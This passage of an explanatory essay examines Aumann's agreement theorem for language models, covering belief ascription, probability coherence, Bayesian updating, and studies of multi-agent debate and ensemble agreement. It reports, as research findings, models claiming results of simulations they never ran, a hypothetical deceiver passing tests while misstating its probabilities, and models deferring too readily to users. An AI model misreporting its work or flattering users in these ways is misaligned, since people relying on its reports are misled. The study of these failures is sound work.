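Mathematics questions show most clearly that a disagreement can be useful even if nobody has private information. They also expose a limit of Aumann's framework that isn't specific to language models. A ken in Samet's sense contains every event that includes the agent's cell, so an agent who knows an event E also knows every event that contains E, and therefore knows every consequence of what it knows. No real reasoner knows that much, and this is called the problem of logical omniscience.

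A mathematical truth holds in every state, so the corresponding event is the whole state space, and every ken contains it. For example, 8,051 equals 83 × 97, so it is prime in no state, and any Bayesian agent assigns probability 0 to the claim that it is prime. Two such agents must agree on this question even if their priors and prompts differ. On other questions, two agents with the same prior and the same prompt are in the same cell, so they must have the same posterior.

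Two copies of a language model can easily disagree about whether a number such as 8,051 is prime. One copy might try a few small divisors, find that none works and say that 8,051 is probably prime. The other might notice that 8,051 = 90² − 7² and factor it as 83 × 97. The disagreement comes from limited computation, which the framework leaves out. It is also a pseudo-disagreement by Konigsberg's definition, yet sending the factors to the first copy settles the question for it.

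Weaker assumptions about knowledge do not remove the problem. Samet's theorems still hold for agents who can fail to know that they don't know something, but even these agents know every consequence of what they know. Aaronson's agents have limited computing power, but he lets them evaluate the quantity in question in any state, so they have difficulty only in interpreting each other's messages. We could instead add impossible states, such as those in which 8,051 is prime, and treat a calculation as an observation that rules them out. The agents would then need a common prior over these states, and it is unclear what that prior should be.

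In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) studied agents who share a prior but cannot compute what a Bayesian would conclude. The agents agree that their estimates satisfy certain easily checked consistency constraints. Hanson found that they can then agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. This average is the same in every state, so different observations of the world cannot explain the disagreement about it.

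This supports Konigsberg's claim that some disagreements do not come from different information. But Hanson's agents have beliefs, and limited computation is enough to explain why they disagree. So if two models differ on a shared prompt, that does not show that they lack beliefs.

### Standards for ascribing beliefs to a model

Researchers have found patterns in models' internal activity that correlate with whether a statement is true. Konigsberg replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. In Konigsberg's view, what matters is whether a model's outputs reflect what it represents internally, and training can make the two differ.

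In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for judging whether an internal representation counts as a belief. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text cannot have beliefs. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because it is useful. A model might likewise represent truth because this helps it predict text. They treat whether models do so as an open question.

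| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, covers combinations of sentences, and stays the same when a sentence is reworded. |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects. |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output. |

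Meeting each standard is a matter of degree. An ordinary thermometer does well on accuracy, but it has no readings for combinations of sentences or for subjects other than temperature. The standards can therefore explain why a thermometer has no beliefs without ruling out beliefs in language models. Herrmann and Levinstein also describe training data and prompts as a model's evidence, but Konigsberg rejects that description.

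Early attempts to find such representations used probes, small separate programs that classify a sentence as true or false from a model's internal activity. One set of probes was over 80% accurate on simple facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter the supposed truth signal inside the model and see whether its answers get worse.

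Other papers use different criteria for belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) ascribes a belief to a model if its answers consistently fit that belief, regardless of its internal workings. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representations by their standard of correctness, which is truth. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that defer too readily to users, follows behavioural economists in using "belief" to mean a probability estimate. Aumann's theorem requires only this last sense of belief, provided the estimates are consistent with one another and change as Bayes' rule requires.

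Researchers can test whether a model's stated probabilities have anything to do with what it does without looking inside it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients in four diagnostic tasks. They asked for the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability summed up everything the model had inferred about the patient, also knowing the decision would not help predict whether the patient had the disease.

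For every model on every task, the decision contained additional information, though the effect was modest for the strongest models. Adding the decision reduced the squared error of predictions by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for OpenAI's GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout. A second test checked whether choices shifted consistently as the stated probability rose, and only one of the sixteen combinations of model and task clearly failed it. These results are evidence that the stated probabilities are connected to the models' behaviour. But as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass such tests without believing the probabilities it reported.

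### Do the probabilities fit together?

Aumann's theorem requires all of an agent's probabilities to come from a single distribution. If they do not, a bettor can exploit the agent with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, it should be willing to pay 0.60 for a contract that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0.50 for a contract that pays 1 if the claim is false. It would then pay 1.10 in total and get back exactly 1.

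Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in models' answers to forecasting questions, such as whether a film's review score will reach 95%. They tested whether the models' probabilities summed correctly, whether models rated a broader event at least as probable as a narrower one, and whether they gave the same probability to different descriptions of the same event. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, they found violations in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for its open model Gemma 4 31B.

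Two copies of a model have the same weights but may not share a prior, because the probabilities they state in separate chats may not fit any single distribution over states of the world. Within one chat, a model can see its earlier answers and make later ones match. That helps a debater stay consistent, but it does not show that the first probability it stated came from a stable prior.

How a researcher extracts a probability also matters. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B about 480 statements paired with their negations, drawn from questions about logical inference and medical research. With the model's reasoning mode off, they measured its probabilities both by reading off the probability it gave to "yes" as the next word and by asking it to state a probability.

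The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. On average, the sum was off by 0.293 for the next-word probabilities and by 0.122 for the stated ones. The next-word probabilities usually added up to less than 1, and in 196 of the 480 pairs "no" was the more probable answer for both the statement and its negation. The stated probabilities tended to add up to slightly more than 1. So even for one model and one question, no single figure is the obvious one to treat as the model's posterior. For TypeSafe's Jev, a model trained to return probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by only 0.064. But when Li and colleagues asked it separately about three labels, exactly one of which had to apply, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average.

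Random variation can look like incoherence. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) reduces it by averaging five answers to each question. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, went further by separating the effects of rewording from inconsistency that persists under every wording. He tested the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z),

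where the sum runs over the possible values z of something the model has to infer. For example, X might be a reported claim and z whether the source is careful or careless. If a model gives a 60% chance that the source is careful, and puts the claim at 90% if so and 50% if not, it should put the claim at 74% overall.

Potash put such questions to seven models in separate calls, using the same 1,590 prompts for each. The direct answers of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figures implied by their other answers by less than two percentage points on average. Other models had larger gaps. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both averaged about six percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Averaging several answers would reduce GLM's inconsistencies, which mostly varied with the wording, but not Gemini's, which largely persisted across wordings.

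These results look better than those from separate chats about future events, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Potash's prompts contained the relevant records. He also measured the size of each gap, but even a small gap can in principle permit a Dutch book.

Potash also knew the correct probability for every question. Within each model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when two figures that should match are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Konigsberg could call the gap a fact about the model, but a user can also take it as evidence that an answer about the world is less reliable.

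### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Coherent probabilities at one moment do not guarantee a correct response to evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this on models that had been through pretraining only, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires

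log[P(c₁ | x)/P(c₂ | x)] − log[P(c₁)/P(c₂)] = log[P(x | c₁)/P(x | c₂)].

The left side is the change in the model's odds, and the right side is the change that the evidence warrants by the model's own probabilities. Over 6,460 cases, the correlation between the two sides ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, and it generally rose with size. But every model updated too little. If the evidence warranted doubling the odds, the Qwen model would typically raise them by about 40%. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall has to do with the evidence phrases being much less probable as text than the candidates' names.

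Models that reason before answering do far better on problems with a definite solution. Filbry and colleagues built a game in which a model must identify one of eight fictional proteins from the results of experiments. The prompt states the prior and all the distributions needed to calculate the posterior, and the invented names prevent the model from relying on memory. Without reasoning, the models soon drifted far from the correct posterior and ended up giving the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian's performance.

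In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula. Models set up the problem correctly, but then used approximations that were too rough or reported results of simulations they had not run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and again came close to the correct answer. These experiments show that such models can do Bayesian updating when they have enough computation and know the relevant probabilities.

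Language models may not have such beliefs by default. A Bayesian should expect its next estimate to equal its current one on average. This rule, which also applied to Alice and Bob, is called the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which Falck and colleagues found that language models violated it on simple synthetic data. Long exchanges may add to the problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' belief updates correlate less with those Bayes' rule requires as their interactions in strategic games grow longer.

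A debate is also harder than the protein game because the transcript does not normally show how the other model's reports depend on its evidence. Even a model that can apply Bayes' rule perfectly may therefore not know how much to change its belief in response to those reports.

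## Why do debating language models converge, and does it make them more accurate?

If language models debated the way Aumann's agents converse, each would change its answer only as far as the messages gave it new information about the question. A message that the sender would have written whatever the truth was would have no effect. A Bayesian's expected squared error falls with every revision, and the answer that seems most probable after a message is right at least as often as the one that seemed most probable before it. So debate would not lower accuracy over many questions, though a single debate could still replace a right answer with a wrong one.

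Debaters that met the Bayesian standard would end up with the same posterior, so they would share any remaining mistakes. Unanimous errors therefore don't prove that models reasoned badly. Better evidence that they fall short of the standard would be convergence that their messages can't explain, or many changes of answer with no gain in accuracy.

In most debate experiments, every model receives the same question and no private evidence. In *PACE*, a framework for comparing multi-agent systems fairly, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves that messages in this setup add no information about the answer. Each message depends only on the question, earlier messages and randomness unrelated to the answer, so an ideal reasoner who read the whole transcript could do no better than one who read only the question. Real models can still gain from thinking for longer, and a peer's message may contain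 a calculation they did not do. But a model can also think for longer on its own, so experimenters need to compare debate with the same models working alone.

### Seven judges and one round of debate

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 solutions to programming problems were correct. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-max, GLM-5-Turbo, Kimi-K2.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.6. They first voted independently. In each of three debate rounds, every judge then saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again. Shu determined whether each solution was correct by running it through a full set of tests.

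Shu dropped a program whenever a judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which left 291 of the 600 after three rounds. Of the 277 programs dropped in the first debate round, 31.1% had split the judges four to three, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. The majority had been right about 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the others. The 291 that remained are therefore mostly easy cases. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of the 277 failures, but the other six judges converged in the same way when Shu excluded it.

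On these 291 programs, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in the first debate round and reached 99.3% by the third. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, 24 majority verdicts were wrong, and 8 of those were unanimous. Afterwards, 22 were wrong, and all of them were unanimous.

Shu concludes that debate erased disagreement among the models, which had been a useful sign that the majority might be wrong. Over all 600 programs, the first majority was right on 65.3% of the four-to-three votes and 85.5% of the rest. Within the 291, however, disagreement was a weak sign of error even before debate. Shu's figures imply that about 7% of the unanimous first verdicts were wrong, compared with 9% of the split ones. Most of the closest votes, where disagreement was most informative, were on programs that dropped out.

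To find out what caused the convergence, Shu repeated the first debate round with parts of the messages removed or replaced. The results below cover the 280 programs that produced readable verdicts in every version.

| What each judge saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the first vote) | 43.2% |
| No peers, only a request to take a careful second look | 83.6% |
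| Invented peers with random verdicts and stock justifications | 78.2% |
| The peers' real verdicts without their reasoning | 89.6% |
| The peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

A second look alone accounts for about 80% of the increase, and seeing the peers' reasoning as well as their verdicts adds only 4.3 percentage points. The judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in all four versions, so the peers mainly affected the direction of the changes. In the real debate, 96.3% of changes went towards the majority that the judge had seen, compared with 89.5% when the verdicts were random.

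The judges who followed a random majority had no way of knowing that its verdicts were invented. Six verdicts from competent judges can be strong evidence, so a Bayesian who believed they were real might have followed them too. The version without peers is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian standard, because those judges received no new information. They may have found errors on a second look, but they can't have converged by influencing one another.

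Some models also changed their verdicts much more often than others. In the real debate, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The ranking of the seven judges by how often they changed was almost the same when the peers' verdicts were random. Shu found similar convergence on 141 mathematics problems, where one round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and unanimous errors from one to seven.

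### Changing an answer with and without peers

Language models can change many of their answers when asked again, even without seeing other models' answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again in three separate conditions: alone, after reading the others' answers, and after reading the others' answers and reasoning. When answering alone, the copies changed 37% of their answers. Counting every change during a debate as persuasion would therefore greatly overestimate the peers' effect.

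Some of the changes did come from peers. Of the answers that copies kept when reconsidering alone, they switched 29.3% to a peer's answer when they saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

The copies were somewhat selective in following their peers. After adjusting for how many peers supported a copy's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that about 33% of copies that started wrong but had a correct peer switched to the right answer, while 24% of copies that started right switched to a wrong one.

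However, the copies' accuracy depended heavily on how many of their peers were correct. When the researchers constructed the peers' answers, the copies were right 14.0% of the time with one correct peer out of four, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Relying on how many advisers agree makes sense when they are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Debate did not make the group's majority vote more accurate than reconsidering alone did. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 76.22% of the time at the start and 77.35% of the time afterward, whether the copies then reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Debate required 57% more tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

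*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control over several rounds. Three copies of a model debated 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. In the control, called reflection, the copies went through the same rounds without seeing each other's responses. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, three small open models whose internal activity they could inspect and alter.

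To find out when answers change, Batra and colleagues forced models to answer after reading their peers' messages but before writing any reasoning. When Qwen later changed its answer in a debate, the forced answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for changes made in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. So the reasoning a model writes in a debate often seems to justify a change that has already happened.

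The models were still sensitive to their peers' arguments. A peer's reasoning without its final answer shifted Qwen's preference between two answers by 1.31 units of log-odds, while the answer alone shifted it by 0.59. One unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with Shu's result that verdicts alone produce nearly all the convergence, because reasoning usually reveals its conclusion, and Shu counted unanimous verdicts rather than measuring the effect on a single model's preferences.

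The models behaved much as Bayesians should in responding more to a peer's track record than to its status. Describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor record on similar questions shifted preferences by 0.56 units for Qwen, 0.88 for Llama and 1.91 for Gemma, while calling the peer a professor instead of a member of the public shifted them by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79 units. Labelling a peer's text as the model's own earlier response increased the text's influence by 0.75 to 1.30 units, which is harder to defend because the peer was a copy of the same model and the wording was identical.

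### How debate can lose right answers

Debate can also make a group less accurate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten different teams of three, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each team's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten teams became less accurate. On MMLU, an older and easier test than MMLU-Pro, seven did, and the accuracy of a team of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%.

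Six of the ten teams improved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team with one copy of each model gained 5.6 percentage points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K. Many of the smaller gains and losses are within sampling error, since each run used only 100 questions per test.

More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not reduce the losses in accuracy and in many cases increased them.

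Counts like these can mislead, because a team that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple formula for the balance. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round, g the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and h the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The expected change in the share of right agents is

(1 − p)g − ph,

which is negative when p is greater than g/(g + h).

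Suppose that in each round 20% of wrong agents correct themselves and 10% of right agents switch to a wrong answer. A team that starts at 50% accuracy gains five percentage points in the first round. A team that starts at 80% loses four, and both move towards 67% in later rounds. The formula assumes that g and h do not depend on how many peers are right, which the results of Hao and colleagues contradict. It still shows how debate can lower accuracy even when wrong agents correct themselves at twice the rate that right agents become wrong. A Bayesian avoids this by requiring stronger evidence to give up an answer that is more likely to be right.

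In *Who Convinced Whom?*, debate was more accurate than a vote taken beforehand by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 for Llama. But all three copies settled on the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous adopted the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

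In longer debates, the three copies almost became one voter. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% in reflection. Batra and colleagues converted the correlation ρ between the agents' correctness into an effective number of independent voters,

3/(1 + 2ρ).

This measure is 3 if the copies are right or wrong independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies disagreed at the start, it fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 in debate and remained between 1.70 and 2.10 in reflection. Perfect reasoners who had reached agreement would also score 1. Three matching answers after a debate should therefore count as one opinion, but the measure doesn't show how accurate that opinion is.

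Other experiments with small models found the same pattern. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test, debating copies of Llama 3.1 8B agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that the tendency to adopt the most common answer best predicted how often a team discarded a correct answer from one of its members.

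Debate does not always produce consensus. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of ordinary debate on one set of 500 questions raised the share with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2%. The share stayed at 0.4% under a stricter format in which agents had to name a ground for each claim.

### Where long discussions settle

Even when no answer is known to be correct, we can ask whether the outcome depends on the participants' initial opinions. In a classic model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person updates their opinion in every round to a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, the group normally converges on a weighted average of its initial opinions, in which more central people have greater weight.

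Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested this with networks of 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They prompted each copy to start out in favour of, opposed to or neutral on a topic such as Bitcoin or veganism, and let it exchange messages with its neighbours for 80 rounds. A separate model converted each message into a score, which the researchers rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

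The copies usually converged, and at a speed that closely matched the theory. But DeGroot's model did no better than chance at predicting whether the group would end up for, against or neutral. Groups tended to end up against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most members started on the other side.

The initial stances came from prompts, so it isn't surprising that the model's own leanings reappeared. Being told to argue for Bitcoin gives a Bayesian no reason to believe in it. Still, the experiment shows that agreement among 20 copies can reflect the model's leanings more than the range of views that went into the discussion.

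*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes how such leanings can grow. It adapts physics models in which many small interactions suddenly produce large-scale order. It predicts that, for a given initial bias and level of randomness in the answers, a group will lock into a biased consensus once the pressure to conform passes a threshold. Experiments, including some on investment decisions and on models acting as judges, supported this prediction. Mixing agents that behave differently weakened the lock-in.

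An earlier theoretical paper, *Multi-LLM Debate*, reached the related conclusion that debate on factual questions merely converges on the majority opinion if the models or their answers are too similar. When that opinion is a misconception from shared training data, the group is likely to adopt it.

### Two meanings of "martingale"

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation of why debate might change many answers without improving them. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a positive weight. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, which is also the probability that the agent states it. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer, usually including itself.

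Let S be an agent's total weight, p its belief in the right answer, and n the number of agents it observes, c of whom give the right answer. Its new belief is

p′ = (Sp + c)/(S + n).

If the observed agents' average belief in the right answer is also p, the expected value of c is np. The expected new belief is then (Sp + np)/(S + n) = p, so on average the belief does not change.

For example, suppose five agents give the right answer a weight of 3 and the only wrong answer a weight of 2, so their belief in the right answer is 0.6. If all five state the right answer, their belief rises to 0.8. If three do, it stays at 0.6, and if none do, it falls to 0.3. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the belief remains 0.6, so it is a martingale. Choi and colleagues conclude that debate does not improve the agents' expected accuracy, so most of the benefit of using several agents comes from voting.

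A Bayesian's estimates are also a martingale, but in a different sense, because the average is taken over both the cases in which an event happens and those in which it doesn't. Suppose a Bayesian gives an event a probability of 0.5 and then receives a report that is right 80% of the time. The two possible reports are equally likely and move the probability to 0.8 or 0.2, so the average is still 0.5.

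If A is true, the report supports it 80% of the time, and the Bayesian's average new probability for A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If A is false, the probability for not-A also averages 0.68, so belief in the truth rises on average in both cases.

In general, if q is a Bayesian's current probability for A and q′ the next one, the average of q′ over the cases in which A is true is

E[q′ | A] = E[q′²]/q = q + Var(q′)/q.

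The first step holds because q′ is the probability of A given the new information, and the second because the average of q′ over all cases is q. So a Bayesian's belief in the truth stays the same on average only if the messages never change the estimate.

In the model of Choi and colleagues, the agents' beliefs do change, but their average belief in the right answer does not. This makes their expected squared error rise. If the right answer counts as 1, the expected error after a round is

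E[(1 − p′)²] = (1 − p)² + Var(p′).

In the example with five agents, it rises from 0.160 to 0.172. A Bayesian whose estimate varied by the same amount would have reduced the expected squared error by 0.012.

The agents update their beliefs by adding up their peers' answers. This rule is Bayesian in form and is a sensible way to learn how often a group gives each answer. But it helps an agent learn which answer is true only if the peers' answers contain evidence that the agent lacks. In the model, each peer's answer is a random draw from a belief just like the agent's own, so a Bayesian who knew this would not change its belief after seeing the answers.

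The martingale result concerns the average agent, and the group's final vote can still get worse. If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If they copy one another until they always agree, each agent's accuracy can stay at 60%, but the majority's accuracy then falls to 60%.

Choi and colleagues checked their prediction by measuring the average accuracy of individual agents in each round, and found it roughly flat. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests the Bayesian property separately by measuring how well a model's initial belief predicts the change that follows. A Bayesian's initial belief should not predict that change at all, whereas a positive relation suggests that the model is entrenching its initial view.

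### Debate or more votes?

In *Debate or Vote*, five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for one copy, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for a simple majority vote without debate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate did better on some individual benchmarks, such as CommonsenseQA, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.7% with debate and 83.0% with voting. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did about equally well with either method on the two benchmarks the researchers tried.

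Debate appears to help partly because it is compared with a single answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models in debates with three agents and three rounds. Compared with one agent, debate raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Debate had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent answers from the same model, and on CommonsenseQA voting was 2.3 points more accurate.

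Reading peers' messages also uses tokens that a model could use for reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) gave models a fixed number of tokens for both, and compared debate with self-consistency, which uses no tokens on peers' messages. Across 980 matched settings with five open models, self-consistency did at least as well in 93%, while debate did significantly better in only 0.5%. The difference was largest when tokens were scarce and nearly vanished when they were plentiful, so the tokens used for communication accounted for much of debate's disadvantage here.

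Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed nine earlier studies of multi-agent systems, most of them about debate. Compared with voting or with a single agent on a matched budget, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average, and they were no more accurate in 74% of comparisons. On average, they were less accurate in eight of the studies and 2.0 points more accurate in the ninth. The sample is not representative, because six of the nine studies began as sceptical audits. In a new test with Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored 1.5 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above.

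### When debate does improve answers

The martingale result assumes that right and wrong answers influence agents equally. To test the effect of changing this, Choi and colleagues prevented agents from abandoning a correct answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%, well above the initial vote. This method requires knowing the right answer, so they also tried two rules that rely on the previous round's majority instead. Under one, agents kept an answer that matched the majority, and under the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, raising accuracy in one version from about 73% to 76%, but this was still slightly below the initial vote.

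Several later papers look for a realistic source of the same advantage. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that if agents weight each other's answers by a confidence score that correlates with correctness, the expected belief in the right answer rises. Calibrated messages would provide such a score. The paper also recommends starting with more varied answers, which doesn't change the martingale but raises the chance that the debate begins with a right answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to debate. It represents the effect of this training as a private critique that each agent adds to what it learns from its peers. If the critique shifts belief towards the right answer on average, the debate does too.

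*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theory by Hu and colleagues that gives a more hopeful result without special training. The theory assumes that each question has a hidden concept that points to the right answer. If at least one response fits that concept closely, expected correctness in the next round is higher than it would be without such a response, and under further conditions the debate can beat the initial majority vote. In *Debate or Vote*, agents can only count responses, whereas Hu and colleagues assume that agents can recognise a good response and give it extra weight.

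Experiments partly support both. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that weak debates look like a martingale but that practical ones can depart from it. The gains were larger on tasks where the first answers included a correct minority answer, which left more room for improvement. The system benefited only if it then selected that answer as its final one.

*Hear Both Sides* (2026) selects which messages to pass on based on how much they differ, to protect such answers. After one round, this method beat majority voting on five of six tasks, by 1.8 to 6.5 percentage points, and was 2.4 points worse on the sixth.

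Using different models can help too. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B made their errors less correlated without noticeably improving their vote.

Aumann's framework suggests that conversation is most valuable when each agent has different evidence. To test this, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B shared facts that favoured a wrong candidate. Each copy also received some of the further facts that together favoured the right one. A single copy with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The debating copies did so only 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing among the four candidates. Only 6% of cases had every copy mention all of its private facts.

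These copies did better than independent voters with the same partial views, who were right 1% of the time using almost the same number of tokens. But when the copies received messages from other questions instead of their peers' real messages, they were right 24.8% of the time. Real messages apparently reinforced the wrong candidate because most copies initially favoured it. The problem also occurs in larger models. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found that groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agents also failed when the decisive facts were divided among them, although agents with all the facts usually succeeded.

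Debate can also correct errors without losing as many right answers if agents run outside tests and keep only the revisions that pass. In a small trial with 80 programming tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured a gain of 8.7 percentage points over debate with irrelevant messages, but the interval around that estimate ran from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 18.8.

Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters or older, cheaper commercial models. Stronger models already score so high on the usual tests that debate has little room to improve their accuracy. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), which used frontier-strength models, a vote of three scored 94.4% on MMLU and debate scored 93.8%. Both scored 99.0% on GSM8K. With about 200 questions per test, the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about four percentage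 points.

Near-perfect scores are harder to reach in forecasting. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 questions from a forecasting tournament. Groups of three made independent forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and revised once. The researchers took the median as the group's forecast and scored it by log loss, which penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what happened.

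In mixed groups with one copy of each model, all given the same information, deliberation reduced the loss from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4% (p = 0.017). Schneider and Schramm did not correct for testing four set-ups, and a simple correction would raise the p-value to about 0.07. Groups of three identical models did not improve. Mixed groups whose members had different information improved by a similar amount, but less consistently. The extra information did not make the independent forecasts significantly better, so the experiment could not show whether the models would have pooled more useful information.

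## What does agreement within an ensemble show?

The agreement theorem does not imply that the members of an ensemble will give matching answers, even if they are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, because no member ever receives the others' answers.

Whoever counts an ensemble's votes has to judge how likely the most common answer is to be right. That depends on whether the members tend to make the same mistakes, which in turn depends on what makes their answers differ.

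### Why members of an ensemble disagree

When a developer samples one model several times on the same prompt, the answers differ only because of random draws, so we should expect some disagreement unless the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. The samples can show that the model is unsure, but not that it is consistently wrong. With more samples, the majority vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right.

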